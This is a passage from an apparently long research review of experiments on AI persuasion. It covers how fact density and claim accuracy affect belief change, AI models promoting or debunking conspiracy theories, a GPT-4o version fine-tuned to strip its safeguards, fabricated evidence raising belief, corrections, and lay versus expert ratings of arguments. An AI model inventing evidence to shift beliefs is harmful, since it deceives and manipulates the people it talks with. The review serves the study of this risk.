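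The first experiment had 1,290 participants and several versions of the conversation. The table shows the four that changed what the AI wrote.

| Version | Instruction to the AI | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Persuade with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Just the facts | Inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | Persuade in as few words as possible | 13.8 |
| No facts | Persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 3.8 |

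The effect of the version without facts may be even smaller than 3.8 points, because in a second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had talked with an AI about an unrelated subject such as cats and dogs.

The AI reduced belief about as much when it only informed people as it did in the baseline version, so it didn't need to try to persuade them. Belief also fell by 11.9 points when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, and by 9.1 when they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds. Each of these versions had fewer than 140 participants, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences from the baseline of at least about 6 or 7 points.

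But the instruction to avoid facts also ruled out reasoning, so the AI couldn't point out that a theory contradicted itself or suggest a more ordinary explanation. Instead, it used stories, metaphors and appeals to the harm that conspiracy beliefs do. The comparison therefore shows that a case built on facts and reasoning is more persuasive than the kind of appeal a model makes without them, but not how much of the difference comes from checkable claims.

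The concise version is a better test of whether the number of claims matters. It cut the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7, with no detectable loss of persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, the slope found for political attitudes, removing 8.5 claims should have reduced persuasion by about 2.6 points. After adjusting for initial belief, Costello and colleagues estimate that the shorter version did 2.7 points better, with an interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 better. That interval narrowly excludes the expected loss, but the slope for political attitudes may not apply to conspiracy beliefs. The AI may also have kept its best evidence and dropped the rest.

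Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, also varied the use of facts, in conversations about elections. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that in the US experiment, about six minutes of conversation with an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Across three elections, models were more persuasive when they relied on information. In the transcripts, fact-based arguments were associated with more persuasion, but so was politeness, and a conversation can have both.

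Not every experiment finds that asking a model for facts makes it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reused the exact information prompt from the 2025 experiments. In August 2025, four newer models argued with US adults about the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. The table shows the increase in the share of people who took the model's side, in percentage points.

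| Model | Basic prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

Averaged over the models, the two prompts did about equally well on both issues. The standard errors are a little over 1 point each, so the small gains for the first three models could be noise, but the drop for GPT-4.1 is harder to attribute to noise. The experiment covered only two issues and used a simple measure of support, so it may have missed a modest average benefit.

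Newer models may also use plenty of facts without being asked, in which case the prompt would add little. That wouldn't explain why the prompt made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. Its replies may have become lists of statistics that ignored what the other person had written. Without counts of the claims under each prompt, it's hard to tell whether more facts stopped helping or the prompt failed to produce more of them.

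### What one more claim is worth

The estimate of 0.30 points per claim measures the effect of adding a fact to a conversation only if the prompts affected attitudes solely through the number of claims. But a prompt that asks for evidence can also change a message's tone or length.

Other comparisons in the same research offer a check on how much each claim adds to persuasion. For each comparison, the last column below divides the difference in persuasion by the difference in the number of claims.

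| Comparison | Extra claims | Extra persuasion (points) | Points per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the eight prompts | n/a | n/a | 0.30 |
| Llama models with the reward model or without | 1.15 | 2.32 | 2.0 |
| Most persuasive conditions or average ones | 16.9 | 6.5 | 0.38 |
| AI at full speed or at human speed | 25 | 4.2 | 0.17 |
| Debaters after coaching or before | 1.6 | 1.0 (not significant) | 0.6 |
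| Baseline or concise replies to conspiracy believers | 8.5 | −2.7 (not significant) | −0.3 |

These values differ too much for the number of claims alone to explain the gains, even allowing for noise and for each claim adding less when there are already many. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims from the reward model would explain only about 0.35 of its 2.32 points. The reward model must have been choosing replies that were better in some other way, such as more relevant ones. In that comparison at least, having more claims mostly accompanied greater persuasiveness rather than causing it.

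The speed limit on AI has a different problem, which is the confound with length and delay described earlier. A fast AI that sends long messages also gives people less time to think of objections. To separate these influences, researchers could have some models send long messages slowly and others send short messages quickly. They could also vary the number of claims in messages of the same length.

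The fit across 13 conditions is hard to interpret because world-class debaters and random laypeople differ in much more than the number of claims they make. With only 13 averages, a few influential conditions can also make a line fit well.

Averages across conditions also don't show how individuals respond. If one person in five shifted by 1.5 points for every extra claim and the rest didn't respond to claims at all, the average would be 0.30 points per claim, even though nobody shifted by that amount.

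The causal claim is therefore plausible but unproven. Telling the AI to provide information increased persuasion in a very large experiment, and forbidding it to use evidence and reasoning sharply reduced persuasion in another. Facts probably contributed to those results. There is less support for the inference that more facts are better, especially once a conversation already contains a dozen or more.

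### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the link between claims and persuasion, and say that their data can't distinguish between them.

Each claim may add a little to the case. For example, someone has three reasons to support a 20 mph limit if they hear that injuries fell after one was introduced, that journeys took only 40 seconds longer and that most residents approved. If every claim added the same amount and nothing else mattered, going from 12 claims to 37 would triple the effect. The effect rose from roughly 10 points to 14, so later claims must add less than earlier ones, or part of the effect must come from something other than claims.

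Another possibility is that most claims do nothing for a given person, but a longer conversation is more likely to include the one that matters to them. A parent may care only about injuries near schools, and a delivery driver only about journey times. Suppose that each claim has a 5% chance of striking home, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n claims does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

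The chance is about 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. Each additional claim raises it by less, with the thirteenth adding 2.7 percentage points and the thirty-eighth adding 0.7.

If that is how facts persuade, an AI that knew which argument a person would respond to could make far fewer claims. The evidence is mixed. In the 2025 experiments, giving models information about the participant increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, but knowing someone's age, party and stated views may not reveal which fact would change their mind. Costello and colleagues found that a single message tailored to a person's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

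Finally, people may treat a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one, a shortcut described by the elaboration likelihood model. Attitudes that rest on such shortcuts tend to fade sooner, so the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, about 5% of its original size and no longer distinguishable from zero.

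This result doesn't support the idea that AI's longer lists of claims persuade more superficially. But the result is only weak evidence against that idea, because the interval for the human effect extends to 1.9 points, about a quarter of the original effect. Both kinds of persuasion had also mostly faded, and people may have used the same shortcut in both.

Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at the distribution of attitude change as well as its average. If every claim adds a little persuasion, most people should move slightly. If persuasion depends on a person finding one particular claim convincing, many people should stay where they are while others move a lot. If the length of the list matters most, adding weak or irrelevant claims should work nearly as well as adding good ones.

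### Signatures and donations

The link between information and persuasion seems weaker for political action than for attitudes. In their comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues cite the petition experiments as evidence that information-dense conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action. A supporter of nuclear disarmament may need a reason to think that signing a petition will achieve something, or just a push to sign it now, rather than another fact about warheads.

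The same study included a donation experiment that took this into account. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI was prompted to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve rather than general facts about the cause.

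The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person relative to a control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

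This result fits the idea that people act on facts about the consequences of acting. But every AI conversation used the same strategy, so the experiment can't show that those facts caused the higher donations. The AI may have been better at asking for money in ways that had little to do with facts. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, and its biggest leads were in helping people plan how to give and in building their commitment step by step, rather than in explaining what a donation would do. Those ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

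## Whether accurate claims persuade more than inaccurate ones

When people talk with an AI, they tend to change their minds more when it makes more claims, even though some of those claims are false. The most persuasive systems often make a larger share of false claims, but there is little evidence that a false claim persuades better than a true one. People mostly seem to respond to both in the same way. An AI that is allowed to invent evidence can therefore argue for a conspiracy theory about as effectively as against it, though it is much less effective at promoting the theory when it has to stick to the truth.

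### How accurate persuasive AI is

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the accuracy of the 466,769 claims in their 2025 experiments, and the scores averaged 77 out of 100. They counted the 81% of claims that scored above 50 as accurate.

The fact-checkers who tested the claim counts for Hackenburg and colleagues also rated accuracy. Their average rating for each message correlated at 0.84 with GPT-4o's. As with the counts, the evenly spread sample probably raised the correlation, and all the messages came from one version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o's scores are probably good enough for comparing conditions, but less reliable for judging a single claim.

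The 81% average hides large differences. The table shows what happened to persuasion and accuracy when the researchers changed the model or its training.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models with the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
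| Ten times more computing power, with the same later training | +1.8 | Higher |

The prompt to use facts and evidence also reduced accuracy in the most persuasive models. With this prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of ones it can state reliably.

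Persuasiveness and accuracy sometimes increase together. Among open models with the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Gains in persuasiveness came with losses in accuracy mainly when developers or researchers changed a model's training or instructions. Newer models weren't reliably more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which was over two years older.

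A lower share of accurate claims can also go with a larger number of them. In the conditions that the researchers predicted to be most persuasive, 30.0% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% across all conditions. Multiplying these shares by the average numbers of claims (22.5 and 5.6) gives a rough count:

| Conditions | Accurate claims | Inaccurate claims | Persuasion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
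| Average | 4.7 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Most persuasive | 15.8 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

In the most persuasive conditions, people encountered about six more inaccurate claims per conversation, but also eleven more accurate ones. Either kind of claim could explain the extra persuasion, as could something else that differed between the conditions.

### Accuracy for opposing candidates

In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, the AI's accuracy depended on which candidate it supported. A search-connected model from Perplexity rated the accuracy of its statements from 0 to 100. In the US experiment, statements for Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower than statements for Kamala Harris. In ordinary conversations, statements for the candidate on the right scored about 2 points lower in Canada and 6 points lower in Poland.

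The regression that Lin and colleagues report implies that the US accuracy gap narrowed from about 35 points in the AI's first message to 9 points in its fourth, mostly because the pro-Trump AI became more accurate. To test whether the gap was specific to their system, the researchers had 12 other models reply to 400 participants' opening messages. The pro-Trump replies scored 49 points lower for accuracy on average. For a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, however, arguments for and against were about equally accurate, with a median score of 90 overall.

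The models had been told to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". For example, a model may have learned from more careful writing about one candidate than the other. The experiments can't show whether this is the reason.

A biased fact-checker could also produce a partisan gap, so Lin and colleagues tested theirs in two ways. They had it rate 207 news articles that three professionals had already assessed. Its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the professionals' average, while the professionals' ratings correlated at 0.62 with one another. An average of three people's ratings is easier to match than any one person's. They also showed 80 of the AI's statements, with Perplexity's evaluations, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. For every statement, these readers agreed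 with the evaluation on average.

The second test is weaker than it looks because the evaluations included reasons and may themselves have persuaded readers. Some statements also scored low for being opinions rather than for containing errors. A statement praising Harris's integrity, for example, scored 0 because the fact-checker considered it subjective and heavily biased. One-sided praise and contested judgements may therefore explain part of the 22.5-point gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

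The less accurate side didn't consistently win fewer votes. The table shows how many more participants said they would vote for a candidate after talking with an AI that supported that candidate than after talking with one that supported the opponent.

| Election | Accuracy gap against the right | Extra votes for the left or centre candidate (points) | Extra votes for the right candidate (points) |
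|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.5 | 3.1 (Harris) | 2.2 (Trump) |
| Canada | 2 | 8.4 (Carney) | 9.8 (Poilievre) |
| Poland, first round | 6 | 9.5 (Trzaskowski) | 6.3 (Nawrocki) |

The intervals for the two candidates overlap widely in each country. The candidates also differed in many ways besides the accuracy of the AI arguments supporting them, so these results are weak evidence about whether inaccuracy makes arguments less persuasive.

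### Whether a false claim persuades better than a true one

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether inaccurate claims cause persuasion by telling one Llama model to use fabricated information. This instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points compared with the ordinary information prompt. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval implied by the reported p-value runs from roughly −1.7 to 0.3, so the instruction probably didn't make the model much more persuasive.

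However, the instruction barely changed what people read. In conversations with 20 claims each, a rise of 2.5 percentage points means one more inaccurate claim in every two conversations. We can therefore conclude little from this test about an AI that invents most of its evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared all their conditions using a regression of this form:

attitude change = a + b × total claims + c × inaccurate claims

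An accurate claim adds b and an inaccurate one adds b + c, so c is the effect of replacing an accurate claim with an inaccurate one. The estimate of c was not significantly positive in any of the experiments, which is consistent with false claims persuading about as well as true ones, or less well. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert likewise stresses that neither this research nor the election study claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive.

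The 2026 comparison with human persuaders gives better evidence that people don't screen out false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion, while the total number of claims explained 89%. If people screened out false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Some of that difference could be chance, since there were only 13 conditions, but accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion when the researchers examined them separately.

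Participants' suspicion that a persuader had lied or made things up rose only slightly with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

One rating of a whole conversation is an imprecise measure of whether people notice errors. Someone might doubt a statistic but put it down to carelessness rather than lying, or distrust an honest partner who sounds pushy. People might do better if asked to pick out the false claims. But the correlation does show that, in ordinary conversation, people's general impression of their partner's honesty was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the partner's claims.

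### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Unlike the experiments on political issues, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came close to giving the AI a clearly true side and a clearly false one, in four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, which left similar room for movement in both directions. They randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for the theory or against it.

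A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. In three of the four experiments, the prompt explicitly allowed the AI to invent evidence for either side, which makes the comparison fairer than if the AI could invent evidence for only one.

The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version that the researchers had further trained to remove nearly all its safeguards. The second used the standard version, and in the third the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average changes in belief and the share of supporting claims that the fact-checking model scored below 40 out of 100.

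| Version of GPT-4o | Change when promoting | Change when debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the AI could invent evidence, it was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. In the first experiment, the difference between the two effects was 1.5 points (interval −1.0 to 4.0). The standard model's safeguards made little difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to.

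One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o agreed and supplied fabricated evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

The experiments had no control group, but this probably doesn't distort the results much, because control participants' beliefs barely changed in the earlier conspiracy experiments.

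Debunking also produced large shifts more often than promotion did, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking conversations moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who talked with the promoting AI. Promotion more often produced small shifts. Perhaps a single strong objection can be enough to make people reject a theory, whereas suggestive evidence mostly makes it seem worth considering. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, but the same difference appeared in the fourth experiment.

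### How people rated the two AIs

In the first experiment, people gave the AI that promoted conspiracy theories better ratings than the one that debunked them:

| Rating | Promoting AI | Debunking AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Adversarial to collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Impartiality (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 (not significantly different) |

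People gave higher ratings for argument strength to the AI whose share of false claims was more than twice the other's, and they considered the two about equally impartial. The standard version of GPT-4o produced the same pattern. In the first experiment, trust in AI also rose slightly more after the promoting conversations.

These ratings may reflect agreement and novelty more than a preference for false claims. Participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the debunking AI challenged their judgement while the promoting AI supported it. They had probably already heard the official account.

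Costello and colleagues also pool all four experiments, including only conversations in which the AI followed its instructions. In this analysis, the debunking AI was rated 0.23 standard deviations higher than the promoting AI. Their discussion mentions only an advantage for the promoting AI, so the pooled figure may have the wrong sign, or the result may have reversed in the later experiments. The safest conclusion is that the promoting AI did better in the first two experiments.

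### Restricting the AI to true claims

Even if people can't tell true claims from false ones, the true side might still have an advantage when both sides are honest, because the other side has less it can say. Someone arguing that a 20 mph limit causes more injuries, for example, may have only a few true facts to use. If she can invent figures, she will never run out, and her opponent's larger supply of evidence becomes much less of an advantage.

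If each claim has a 5% chance of persuading a listener, as in the earlier example, the side defending a false conclusion has a 46% chance of success with 12 claims. An honesty rule that left it with only four usable claims would lower that chance to 19%, even if listeners never noticed a lie.

The results of the accuracy instruction fit this idea in one respect. The instruction cut the effect of promotion from 11.9 points to 4.6 but did not significantly reduce the effect of debunking. From the published intervals, I estimate that it could have reduced the debunking effect by up to 5 points or increased it by about 1. Being allowed to invent evidence seems to make much more difference for the side with less real evidence.

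Part of the reduction came from the AI changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory truthfully, it didn't try, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. If x is the effect in the remaining conversations, then

0.852 × x + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.6

which makes x about 7.9 points. Compared with the standard model's 11.9 points, about 4 points of the reduction came from weaker arguments and a little over 3 from conversations in which the AI didn't promote the theory. The split is rough, since the AI probably gave up on the theories that were hardest to defend. Costello and colleagues read 60 such conversations and found that the AI often ended up arguing against the theory as it began to present accurate facts. That is what one would expect if it lacked true claims in the theory's favour.

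However, the average number of substantive, relevant claims per conversation hardly changed, from 12.6 with the standard model to 12.0 with the accuracy instruction. These averages combine promotion and debunking, so the number could have dropped modestly on one side, but there is no sign that promoters ran short of things to say. The true claims available to them may have been less convincing than invented ones.

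People can also mislead others without saying anything false, which researchers call paltering. A campaigner against the 20 mph limit could truthfully say that injuries rose on one street after the change and leave out that they fell across the town. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief still rose by 11.5 points with the standard model and by 5.1 points with the accuracy instruction.

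That comparison is evidence against the idea that false claims caused most of the persuasion. The instruction may have changed more than accuracy, for example by making the AI add context that weakened its case. But nobody randomly assigned conversations to be accurate, and the most accurate ones may have been about theories that had more real evidence.

The figures of 11.9 and 4.6 points also come from two separately recruited samples. Participants in the accuracy experiment were about 11 years younger on average, and the researchers treat all its results as exploratory. The comparison between promotion and debunking within that experiment is stronger because it was randomized. Debunking had more than twice the effect of promotion.

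### Differences between models

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked with one of four newer models. The models all had their developers' normal safeguards, and the prompt again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Change when promoting | Change when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
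| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | n/a | 3.6% |

Among the three models that usually followed the instruction, Claude had the smallest share of false claims and the largest persuasive effect, while Gemini had the largest share and the smallest effect. Three models are far too few to establish a trend, and Gemini also refused more often, but these results don't support the idea that lying more makes a model more persuasive.

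When asked to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. The people it was asked to persuade became less convinced of the theory. A developer can therefore build a model that resists this kind of request, but other leading models at the time did not.

Costello and colleagues also asked these participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After promotion, the share who would post in favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and none of these increases was significant.

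Debunking affected posts more than promotion did, even among people whose belief hadn't moved towards the AI's side. People may worry about looking foolish if they share something false, and may need more evidence to speak publicly than to adjust a private rating. The posts were hypothetical, so real sharing might differ, but the result shows that a false argument can do well on one measure of persuasion and poorly on another.

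### Studies in which deception did better

Some studies found deceptive arguments more persuasive. In Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues had models write short arguments using several prompts, one of which allowed invented facts, statistics and sources. People rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument. The prompt that allowed invention produced the most persuasive arguments overall.

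The models in that study are now several generations old, but the reason for the result may still apply. A model writing from memory may have few exact figures to give unless it invents them. When it is allowed to make things up, it can add precise numbers and named sources, which make the argument more specific but less accurate. In the Llama experiment, both prompts already asked for plenty of facts, so fabrication could add less.

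*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini. When the model combined fabricated statistics with arguments tailored to the person, it had a 51% chance of moving them towards its side, compared with 32% for fixed arguments written by people. The conditions also differed in who wrote the arguments, whether the exchange was interactive and whether it was personalized, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure how much the false statistics added. The sample is also very small.

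Danry and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether statements such as news headlines were true, then showed them an AI's verdict with an explanation. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more often than honest ones did, but the two push people in opposite directions. If someone already rates their belief in a true headline at 70 out of 100, an honest explanation can raise that by at most 30 points, while a deceptive one can lower it by up to 70. People who are usually right initially will therefore tend to move further when the AI is wrong. Costello and colleagues largely avoided this imbalance by recruiting people who were unsure.

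These results are consistent with the idea that inventing evidence helps speakers mainly when they lack enough real, specific evidence. That would explain why permission to lie helped arguments for conspiracy theories much more than arguments debunking them. No experiment has tested this idea directly by giving people arguments that differ only in whether their figures are true or invented, on both the true and the false side of a question.

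### Corrections and fact-checking

False claims may persuade people at first but be easy to undo. After the conversations in which the AI promoted a belief, Costello and colleagues told participants that it might have used false information. A new instance of GPT-4o then read the earlier conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below. In the fourth, participants in the debunking group also had a correcting conversation, which left the effect of debunking intact.

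The conditions for this correction were close to ideal. It came immediately, addressed the exact claims each person had just read, and followed a warning that the first AI might have misled them. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because they could tell the researchers wanted them to. A correction that arrived a week later would probably have much less effect.

An automatic fact-checker could flag false claims during the conversation, but how many it would catch depends on how the AI misleads. With a cut-off of 40 out of 100, it would have flagged 89% of Gemini's supporting claims for conspiracy theories but only 41% of Claude's, even though Claude changed beliefs more. It would have flagged about 6% of GPT-4o's under the accuracy instruction, and those conversations still raised belief by 4.6 points on average.

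The experiments didn't test whether people would use such a tool or believe it. To counter paltering, the fact-checker would have to check individual claims and also supply what the argument left out, such as the fall in injuries across the rest of the town.

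## Lay ratings compared with expert judgement

Specialists in argument mostly prefer the same short arguments as lay raters, but the two groups agree much less about longer debate posts. People with little scientific training give credit for scientific facts that explain nothing, while researchers in the field tend not to. People who work in political persuasion seem hardly better than anyone else at predicting which messages will change minds.

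An expert can be someone who knows the subject, has studied argument, or persuades people for a living. A road-safety researcher could say whether a 20 mph limit is likely to cut injuries by 30%. A logician who knows nothing about roads could say whether figures from one town justify a rule for every town. A campaigner might know that residents care more about parking than about either question. If lay raters agree with the logician, we learn little about whether the researcher would accept the figures or whether the campaign would succeed.

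### Short arguments rated by specialists

Wachsmuth and colleagues compared the workers' choices in Habernal and Gurevych's debate-website study with ratings by three experts, who had scored 304 of the same arguments from 1 to 3 on overall quality and 14 narrower qualities. As *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) points out, all three experts co-wrote the paper that introduced the rating scheme. They specialised in analysing arguments and had no special knowledge of the topics.

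To compare the two groups, the researchers checked whether the experts had given a higher score to the argument that the workers preferred. They summarised the results with Kendall's tau, which, if ties are left out, is

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (pairs that agree + pairs that disagree)

For overall quality, tau was 0.64. Without ties, that would mean the experts sided with the workers in about 82% of pairs.

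The table shows tau for the qualities most relevant to factual content, with two others for comparison. The last two columns cover only the pairs in which workers gave a particular reason for their choice.

| Expert rating | All 736 pairs | Winner has more details, facts or better reasoning (536) | Loser has no credible evidence or facts (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
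| Reasons are enough to support the conclusion | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Reasons are relevant to the conclusion | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Reasons are believable | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Author seems credible | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

When workers said that the winner had more details or facts, the experts agreed with their choice about as often as usual. They agreed somewhat more often when workers complained that the loser had no evidence, but the last column has only 115 pairs, so the increase could be noise. The experts therefore don't seem to regard a preference for facts as a lay mistake.

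Wachsmuth and colleagues were surprised that complaints about missing evidence were so weakly linked to the experts' ratings of whether the reasons were believable. One explanation is that a reason can be easy to believe without evidence. For example, most people accept that it is good to help others, but that does little to settle whether the common good matters more than personal pursuits.

Having more facts than a rival also didn't make an argument good by the experts' standards. Experts gave arguments that workers praised for their details, facts or reasoning an average overall quality score of 1.57 out of 3, compared with 1.55 for arguments that workers criticised for having no facts. The two groups come largely from different pairs, and an argument can be judged more convincing than its rival and still be weak.

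### When lay people use the experts' scale

Lay people and experts may disagree partly because they answer different questions. Wachsmuth and colleagues therefore asked 102 online workers to rate the 304 arguments on the same 15 scales the experts had used, with ten ratings per argument. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

The average worker rating and the average expert rating had an alpha of 0.43 for overall quality, which is within the range of the experts' agreement with one another (0.26 to 0.51, depending on which quality they rated). Workers and experts agreed fairly well on whether the reasons were believable (0.49), but much less on whether the reasons were enough to support the conclusion (0.18). They agreed less than chance would predict on whether the argument dealt with enough counterarguments (−0.17).

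This matters for factual content because the value of one more fact depends largely on whether the existing support is enough. A lay rater may recognise a believable fact and still misjudge how much it proves. However, the figure of 0.18 is unreliable. When the researchers split the workers into two groups of five, one group's agreement with the experts on this question was 0.34 and the other's was −0.04. Giving more weight to reliable workers raised the overall figure to 0.31.

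Clearer instructions also help. In *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020) cut the 15 scales to four and turned the rest into guiding questions, such as whether the justifications "provide enough support to draw a conclusion". When new workers rated 200 of the same arguments this way, their agreement with the experts was 0.55 for overall quality. For cogency, which covers how believable, relevant and sufficient the reasons are, it was 0.46, compared with 0.27 in the earlier study.

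### Longer arguments from three kinds of website

Ng and colleagues then collected ratings for 5,285 arguments from debate forums, a question-and-answer site and restaurant reviews. The texts were 70 to 200 words long, according to *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020), which describes the same collection. The experts here had advanced degrees in linguistics, and the researchers had trained them for the task. The experts and the lay raters both rated the same 1,138 arguments.

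The table compares the agreement between the two groups' average ratings with the agreement among individual experts in earlier trials.

| Type of text | Experts and lay raters, cogency | Experts and lay raters, overall | Experts with each other, cogency | Experts with each other, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate posts | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Answers to questions | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
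| Restaurant reviews | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Averaged ratings should normally agree better than individual ones. For answers to questions, the lay and expert averages did agree better than individual experts agreed with each other. For debate posts they did not, which suggests that the two groups judged those posts by different standards. The comparison is rough because the experts' trials used different arguments.

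Agreement on these debate posts was also far lower than the 0.55 that lay raters reached on the older set with the same instructions. Ng and colleagues suggest that the older arguments were simpler, as many were a single sentence. Irony also made posts harder to rate. One post defended censorship by saying that if everyone repeated what the leader said, the country wouldn't need its firing squads. Three experts gave it 1, 2 and 5 out of 5 for effectiveness, apparently because they disagreed about whether the author was joking. Model-written arguments are rarely that ambiguous, but they are often long, so good agreement on single sentences may not carry over to them.

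Lay raters also separated the qualities less than the experts did. For debate posts, the correlations between their average scores on the four scales ranged from 0.83 to 0.96. A person impressed by an argument's figures may therefore also rate its reasoning and clarity highly. Part of the difference between lay raters and experts is probably statistical, because an average of ten lay ratings contains less noise than an average of up to three expert ratings, and noise lowers correlations.

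Some evidence suggests that lay people respond most to an argument's effectiveness, which covers clarity, credibility and emotional appeal. Ng and colleagues describe an earlier study by Gretz and colleagues, in which people judged whether they would recommend an argument to a friend for use in a speech. On a sample of 100 arguments, those judgements correlated most strongly with effectiveness. Lauscher and colleagues found the same when they used a model to rate the whole collection. But none of the rating scales measures how many facts an argument contains, so the studies can't show whether experts and lay raters would react differently to an argument with more facts.

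### Crowd favourites under formal rules

A more recent study, *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), uses a set of rules in place of the expert. The researchers built a debating platform called PERSUASIO and ran 192 debates on it about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. The debaters were 13 computer science students and three language models: GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. In 144 of the debates both sides were models, in 36 a person faced a model, and in 12 both sides were people.

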